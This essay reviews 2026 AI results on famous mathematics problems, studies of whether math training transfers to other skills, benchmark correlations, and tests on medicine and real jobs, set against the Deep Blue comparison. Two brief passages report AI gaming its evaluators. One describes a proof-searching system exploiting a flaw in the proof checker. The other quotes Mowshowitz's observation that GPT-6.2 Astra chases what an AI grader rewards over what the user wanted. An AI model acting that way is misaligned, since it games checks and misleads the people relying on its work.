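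Yang-Hui He sees no pattern yet in which kinds of problem models have solved. He notes that the people prompting the models were nearly always serious mathematicians who knew what to ask and how to recognise an answer. He gives one exception, an Erdős problem that an amateur with school-level mathematics got a model to solve.

### September: Navier–Stokes with an external force

The Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly will always continue to do so, or whether the equations can lead to infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that they can, if a smooth external force acts on the fluid. The case with no force is still open. The official problem includes a force, but most experts left it out because they assumed it would make no difference. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa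 had realised that the force might be used to make the equations break down, and everyone agrees that the proof builds on their approach.

Aaronson estimated that the computing cost at least about $15 million, and thought a week later that probably no human had yet read and understood the 166-page solution. OpenAI had fully formalized its results in Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Hales also lists the theorem among formally proved results in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026).

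Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had already used the same approach, with Anthropic's models, on the simpler equations for fluids without friction. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI sent its model a single prompt only after information about their work had reached the company. Howlett reports that OpenAI denied the allegations.

Whoever is right, people supplied the central idea, so the proof is weaker evidence of originality than the unit distance disproof, even though the problem is far more famous. It is still strong evidence that a model can carry out a very long, difficult argument that no person had managed to complete.

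### October: 372 problems at once

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They contain solutions to, or progress on, 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had tried, about 9%. Most of the results came from a single prompt, with no further guidance.

Leading models now get full marks at the olympiad, so research is still much harder for them. But 9% is not comparable to an exam mark, because nobody had solved any of these problems before and some may have no solution that anyone could find.

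Fewer than half of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Neal McBurnett downloaded all the formal proofs and checked their consistency with his own tools, as he describes in *After the heroes* (2026). The manuscripts without a complete Lean proof need human readers, and some contain errors. OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a mistaken sign, according to Retraction Watch. Yang-Hui He reports general agreement that the results range from work worthy of a Fields Medal to claims that are wrong. The 372 results therefore include some that are certain and others that are only probable, although the fully checked ones alone would be a remarkable number from one model.

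### November: the Riemann hypothesis

The points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero determine how much the number of primes up to x differs from a smooth estimate. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros lie on one vertical line, which would make the differences about as small as they can be.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), a guide drawn from the Lean code, divides the argument into three steps:

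1. Certain weighted sums over the primes up to x stay below roughly √x throughout ranges that start as far out as you like.
2. A zero to the right of the line would push some of those sums above that limit, so there are no such zeros.
3. A known symmetry of the function then rules out zeros to the left of the line.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step. In an account quoted by Mowshowitz, Alpöge says that he and Claude adapted an argument Stepanov had used for an easier version of the problem, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. The argument relies on counting how many times a root is repeated, which you can detect by differentiating the polynomial, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Ideas from a simpler case led the pair to imitate repetition with a chain of theta lifts, which are constructions from the theory of highly symmetric functions. Claude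 suggested that the chain should have √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X, or 1,000 for a sum up to a million. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

Alpöge's timeline runs from an OpenAI announcement on 6 October to the finished proof on 16 November, after months of earlier work with Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between Alpöge's repeated expert guidance and OpenAI's single prompts. The unit distance disproof and the October results are therefore better evidence of what a model can do alone than the year's most famous result, which is evidence of what a leading mathematician and Claude can do together.

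Alpöge released the proof on 20 November, and volunteers verified it within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they confirmed. Mathlib states the hypothesis correctly, dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines without errors, and two independent tools found that the code proves exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, also accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept an invalid proof. This precaution is useful because an AI system that searches for anything a checker will accept could find a flaw in the checker instead of a proof.

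### What the results refute

The prediction that the models' mathematical skill would stop at contests was wrong. Some of the year's results were counterexamples and others were long general proofs. They spanned several fields and came from two companies' models. No plausible collection of olympiad techniques would be enough to produce them.

These results do not show that practice on contest problems caused the success in research. The models of 2026 had more training of every kind than those of 2025, perhaps including a great deal on research mathematics, and some had far more computing power to work with. But the developers got from contests to research by improving the same general kind of model, whereas improving Deep Blue's chips would not have got it beyond chess.

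*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) offers some evidence against the simplest version of the sceptical claim that models only recombine proofs they have read. It compares AI proofs of propositions in Euclid's *Elements* with the human ones by which earlier results each proof relies on. Two AI proofs resembled each other nearly twice as much as an AI proof resembled a human one. The *Elements* is among the most widely copied books in mathematics, so a model that merely repeated what it had read should have stayed closer to Euclid.

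In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador nevertheless compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's brute force. Every theorem follows from the axioms, so finding a proof means finding a path through a vast tree of arguments. Zador thinks no person knows enough mathematics to search that tree as widely as an AI can. Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, mapped five Lean proofs onto 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof had steps in 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields, both the highest figures among the five proofs.

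The method is rough, because it assigns steps to fields mostly by file name, and a proof of 17 million lines has more chances to move between fields than a short one. If the pattern is real, though, it counts against the comparison with Deep Blue, which searched quickly through positions in one game. Connecting distant fields requires knowing a lot about each of them.

These results refute any claim made in 2025 that the systems' ability would not extend beyond contests, but they do not test the broader sceptical claim that the systems are good only at domains where answers can be checked. Mathematics as a whole may be such a domain. Every problem described here had a precise statement before a model began work on it, and a program could in principle check each answer.

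### Theorems and understanding

Many mathematicians deny that proving theorems is the main point of their work. The open letter that Adam Frank quotes is one example. David Bessis, who left academic mathematics to found a machine-learning company, argues this from experience in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026). The theorem he ranks as his second best was easy to prove and even to state exactly. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding the definitions that made it easy to express. Other mathematicians adopted the definitions, which appear in a 700-page book.

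In Bessis's view, the profession rewards hard proofs and gives no credit for definitions. AI could therefore disrupt how mathematicians earn their reputations while hardly affecting what he considers the real work. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives a historical parallel. Niels Abel proved in the 1820s that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree. Mathematicians have essentially forgotten his original proof, but the concepts Évariste Galois developed for the same subject transformed algebra.

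The Riemann proof fits this objection well. According to Torres, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A few days after the release, the number theorist Kevin Buzzard, quoted by McBurnett, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Tao had anticipated something like this in his lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July. According to *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026), he said a new result has to go through five stages: generating a proof, checking it, explaining it, publishing it and working it into the form that later generations will learn. Tao thought AI was already strong at the first stage and improving quickly at the second, while the other three still needed people. He wants mathematicians to care less about who proves something first and more about digesting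 proofs.

The best reply is that people have already extracted ideas from at least one AI proof. Alon and colleagues simplified the AI's unit distance proof, made it somewhat more general, and traced its main ideas to earlier work by other mathematicians. Sawin then learned enough from the proof to improve on its result.

An AI proof can therefore contain ideas that people can understand and use. The Riemann proof may contain such ideas too. The guide to its architecture already divides it into 14 components, and Alpöge expects other mathematicians to simplify it massively. But people did much of the work of extracting the ideas, which is far easier with a short argument than with 17 million lines of code.

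The reply does not fully answer Bessis, because the part he considers hard comes before there is anything to prove. In each of the famous cases, people had already formulated the question and the concepts in it. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics, including proposing conjectures and insightful definitions. Yang-Hui He is neutral on whether AI will create new fields, but he thinks solving open problems already takes creativity and sees no reason why AI could not build up to creating fields. Telling whether they are right will be harder than verifying the Riemann proof was. Lean can confirm that a definition makes sense, but mathematicians may have to use it for years to find out whether it is a good one.

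## Whether the ability extends to work that cannot be checked automatically

A program could in principle check every answer that AI gave to an open problem in 2026. Most paid work can't be checked this way. No program can establish, for example, that a research project deserves a year of someone's time. Deep Blue's skill did not extend beyond chess. If skill trained on checkable problems likewise does not extend to work that can't be checked, Marcus's comparison has some merit, even though today's systems handle a far wider range of tasks.

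### Training on mathematics and testing on other work

The most direct way to find out is to train a model on mathematics alone and see whether it improves at anything else. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* with Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from Alibaba that had only learned to predict text. They trained copies of it on the same mathematics problems by two methods: reinforcement learning, which rewarded each correct final answer, and imitation, in which a copy learned to reproduce correct solutions written by a larger model. The table shows the average percentage score on each of three groups of four tests.

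| Tests | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, programming, planning, medical questions) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks needing little reasoning (such as following instructions) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 where the table has 51.0, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model solved 40.6% of a set of programming problems, up from 29.7%, and answered 57.7% of a set of hard science questions, up from 42.6%. These gains show that what it learned also applied outside mathematics.

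The averages make the transfer look broader than it was. About two-thirds of the gain in other reasoning came from the planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. The copies trained by imitation scored about 69% on the same test, so the original model may have scored low only because it answered in the wrong format. Scores rose by only 2.6 percentage points on medical questions and 0.8 on following instructions.

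Training by imitation cut the score for following instructions from 69.2% to 42.3%. Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested more than 20 existing reasoning models. Models trained by reinforcement learning tended to carry some of their mathematical gains to other work, while models trained by imitation often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning. Anyone who had tested only the models trained by imitation would have concluded that mathematical skill in language models is narrow, when the training method was probably the cause.

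The researchers also compared the models' predictions before and after training. Reinforcement learning changed the predictions much less than imitation did, and the words it affected most included "But" and "So", which connect the steps of an argument in any subject. This counts a little against the suggestion that training on checkable answers builds something like a separate proof checker inside the model, though word counts are weak evidence of how a network works.

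A program can mark all twelve of those tests. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, also tested open-ended requests, which have no correct answer. They trained a smaller Qwen model on 5,000 prompts at a time and separately varied the source of the prompts and the source of the reward. In some runs, a program compared the model's final answer with the known one. In others, a reward model, which is a second network trained on people's preferences between answers, scored each response.

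| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Open-ended (AlpacaEval 2) | Open-ended (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answers checked | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The first two columns of scores are percentages of correct answers. The last two are win rates, meaning how often another language model, acting as judge, rated the trained model's answer above a rival's.

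Training on automatically checked mathematics also improved open-ended answers, producing 45% of the gain from training on conversation by one measure and 71% by the other. Learning to write tidy replies can't fully explain this, because a copy of the model that had imitated 5,000 sample conversations won only 2.6% of the time on AlpacaEval 2.

However, the improvement seems to be limited. Another team's model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, did no better on open-ended requests (30.3% and 65.0%). Training against a checker improved unchecked work, but results stayed well below what direct training achieved, which is the best experimental support for Marcus's view.

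The last row of the table is harder for a sceptic to explain. The copy trained on conversation received no signal during reinforcement learning about whether its answers were correct, yet it did about as well as the copy trained on mathematics, or better, on most of the tests with checkable answers. It did worse on the hardest contest problems (11.7% against 14.3%) and on one of the two programming tests (56.4% against 61.1%). Developers can therefore train directly on open-ended work, using a learned judge where no checker exists, instead of relying on skills to transfer from mathematics. However, such a judge may inherit the tastes and blind spots of the people it learned from, and a model trained to score well with it may acquire them too. Since a language model also gave the final marks, some of the gain on open-ended requests could come from matching a judge's tastes and blind spots.

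Both experiments used models far smaller than those developers sell, and a few hours of training on 5,000 prompts probably drew out abilities the model already had. Nobody outside the leading companies has been able to repeat the comparison on a leading model. Both experiments still found some transfer, whereas Deep Blue had none.

### Why scores on different tests rise together

New models usually improve on many tests at once, which looks like the growth of one general ability. People show the same pattern. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single factor, g, to explain this. A common factor in this sense is one number for each person or model that largely predicts all their scores.

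A standard way to look for one is to find the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much as possible of the variation among the test-takers. If there are K tests and every pair has the same correlation r, the sum captures this share of the variation:

(1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

Four unrelated tests give a share of 25%, which is just one test's worth. Four tests that correlate at 0.9 give 92.5%.

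A single general factor typically explains 40–60% of the variation in people's scores across cognitive tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found a share of 90% for 19 language models on five benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports about half for a larger and more varied set. Epoch AI also found a median correlation of 0.73 between different benchmarks' rankings of the same models. The correlation was nearly as high for benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, as for benchmarks from the same category.

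None of this proves that skill in one field produces skill in another. Part of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. Among pupils aged five to fifteen, shoe size and vocabulary would correlate strongly because both increase with age, even though neither causes the other. Epoch's data for one benchmark run from GPT-2, released in 2019, to a Claude model of late 2025, and the Claude model would score higher on almost any test.

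The more serious difficulty is that developers train on many kinds of task at once. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves them all. In the "contingent" one, each ability takes separate work, and developers do that work because their customers want every ability. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

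Epoch's analysis offers a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. After removing the common factor, it found a weaker second pattern that mostly distinguished Claude models, which were relatively good at operating computers and carrying out multi-step tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the benefits evidently did not spread evenly. Similar unevenness persisted into autumn 2026. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's model scores a record 170 on Epoch's index for mathematics but only 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167.

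Krakauer reports a larger change. On a set of four benchmarks, the common factor's share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. If training in reasoning had lifted every ability together, the share should have stayed high. But the 64% figure comes from only four models. By then, the leading models were also close to full marks on some of the older tests, and when models score about the same, the remaining differences are partly noise and correlate poorly. Researchers also disagree about the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one study of language models found three and another found one.

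A better test would use a task that developers had no reason to train on. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) mentions two attempts. Models have improved at puzzles from a game whose name Epoch keeps secret, and they build large programs nearly as well in obscure programming languages as in common ones. These results are hard to explain if every skill needs its own training data. But a program can check the answers to both tasks, and in August 2026 Epoch considered it an open question how far reinforcement learning generalises to tasks that are harder to verify.

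The correlations between benchmark scores show that current models are broader than Deep Blue, which would have scored nothing on every benchmark except chess. A current model that scores high on one test usually scores high on dozens. That breadth could still come from developers preparing models for each field separately. Users may not care about the difference, but it affects how well a model can be expected to perform in a field that no developer has worked on.

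### Judgement in medicine and research

One can also ask whether models have a skill, regardless of where it came from. Medicine is a natural test case, since Marcus's point about the Riemann proof was that doctors have nothing like mathlib.

On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published results in *Science* for MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system built on language models. The system started with limited information about a patient, asked questions, ordered tests, and revised its diagnosis as results came in. On 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it reached the expected diagnosis 83% of the time, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians reached it in 36% of the same cases with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians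 47%.

The patients were simulated from written records, and the physicians worked alone, whereas a hospital would send a very hard case to specialists. Journals also choose such cases because they are unusual, which may favour a system trained on far more text than any doctor has read. The emergency cases partly address that last concern, as does an earlier study of an OpenAI reasoning model that included real patients from a Boston emergency department. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reported that the model matched and often outperformed doctors there. Neither study shows that patients would recover faster, and Microsoft is planning a trial at the same Boston hospital.

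These results are strong evidence against the idea that language models are good only at formal domains. Nobody can deduce a diagnosis such as lupus from axioms, and the system had to decide what to find out next, which is close to what Adam Frank thought AI was bad at. The results are weaker evidence about work that nobody can check, because each published case came with a diagnosis that doctors had eventually confirmed, and the examiners could compare the system's answer with it. Many medical decisions have no confirmed answer, such as whether a frail patient of 85 would want an operation.

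In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested models' judgement on questions with no answer key. Models had to say which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, and their answers were compared with the opinions of experienced researchers. Such opinions are unreliable, so the team looked for cases where they were firm. Four researchers scored each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before discussion and 68% afterwards for judgements they felt strongly about. Keeping only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five raised agreement to 77% and left 92 pairs.

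The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, or about 55 of the 92. Guessing at random would do at least that well about 4% of the time, so with many models tested, one could have scored that high by luck. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models at long computer tasks, scored near chance.

The failure may be more specific than a lack of judgement. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. That implies it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs in which they answered the same one, much worse than chance. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the assigned question. A consistent bias like this might be fairly easy to correct.

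Each model's margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the test can't show which models judge best. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, and it was evidently not as good at judging research proposals as it was at proofs.

TASTE measures agreement with experts, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which were better. A model with excellent but unconventional judgement would therefore score badly, but that seems unlikely to explain scores this close to chance. Even an unconventional judge should agree with experts about the clearest cases, and the team had selected for clear cases. Of the results here, this one best fits Marcus's view, although it comes from a single small test in one field.

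### Long tasks from real jobs

Judging proposals is a small part of a job. Several groups have instead given models whole assignments and had people assess the results as they would a colleague's work.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and the assessors judged the work by the standard they expect of employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, at 65% on average. In an earlier attempt, AI had failed every task that an Epoch researcher took from his own job. A month after the October results, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two that led Epoch's general capability index, and none met the employee standard.

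An employer could not necessarily hand over 65% of the work to a system that scores 65%. If a third of a research plan is wrong, somebody has to find out which third, and starting again may be quicker.

Freelance projects are a stricter test because a client either accepts the work or doesn't. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* covers projects in architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and other fields. People counted an AI's work as a success only if it was at least as good as what a paid professional had delivered. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the test first came out. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%.

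Both sides can use these figures. Models that prove theorems nobody else could prove still fail most freelance commissions, which is very odd for a general intelligence. But the success rate on these commissions, which no program can grade, rose about sixfold. If training had improved only checkable skills, success rates in animation and architecture should have stayed low.

The lack of an automatic checker probably does not explain where models are weak, either. Software is among the easiest kinds of work to check, since a program either passes its tests or fails them. Yet in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on 206 professional tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and biology, but did badly at software engineering. Epoch AI also had models play *Earthborne Rangers*, a long and complicated board game with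 21 objectives. The score is exact, but the models of mid-2026 fell far short of an expert, who completed 20 objectives. A detailed strategy guide helped the models complete only two to three and a half more.

The length of a task may matter as much as whether it can be checked automatically. The board game, the freelance projects and Epoch's office tasks all require a model to keep track of a great deal and to notice when an early decision has turned out badly. Most of them also leave part of the goal unstated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. He adds that it seems very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user had in mind. One would expect this behaviour from a model that had trained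 for a long time against graders. Testing the model on a famous conjecture would never reveal it, because the goal is fully specified.

### Effects outside the tests

Russell and Marcus point out that Deep Blue changed little outside chess. Current AI has wider effects, but Hong and colleagues observe that its economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than the list of benchmarks on which it has overtaken people. They think this is partly because benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade, and partly because developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks.

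Another probable reason is that people who use AI for work still mostly use it for only part of a task, according to Epoch AI's polling.

Suppose, as an invented example, that writing code takes 40% of the time behind a software release, and AI makes that part four times as fast. If everything else takes as long as before, the whole job takes 0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 4, or 70% of the original time, and a team can release about 43% more. Even if the AI never fails at coding, the remaining work keeps the overall gain moderate.

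The calculation doesn't explain why everything else would take as long as before. A system that could do the whole job would also speed up deciding what to build, reviewing the code and finding users. Models may not yet do those parts well enough, which would support the sceptics. Alternatively, companies may not have let them try, or customers may be busy. Epoch's polling result is consistent with each of these explanations.

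Epoch AI notes that even if AI produced many more new scientific ideas, the need to test them physically could slow their effect on the world.

Nobody used Deep Blue for any work outside chess. IBM declined a rematch and retired the machine, which ended up in museums. Its chess chips were housed in a computer from a line that IBM already sold for scientific and business work, but no customer had any use for the chips. The approach flourished within chess. In 2006, nine years after Deep Blue's win, a program called Deep Fritz beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik. It ran on a desktop computer that was far cheaper than Deep Blue, but it could still only play chess. Professional players now routinely prepare with chess programs.

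So on usefulness, the comparison with Deep Blue already fails. But a narrow system can be useful too, as AlphaFold is.

Which parts of the work AI can take over is better evidence of generality than how many hours it saves. A system could save hours on writing code or searching the literature and still be poor at most other stages of the work. It would be stronger evidence if companies began to let AI choose what to build, or if scientists let a model decide which of their untested hypotheses to drop, and they were satisfied with the results a year later.
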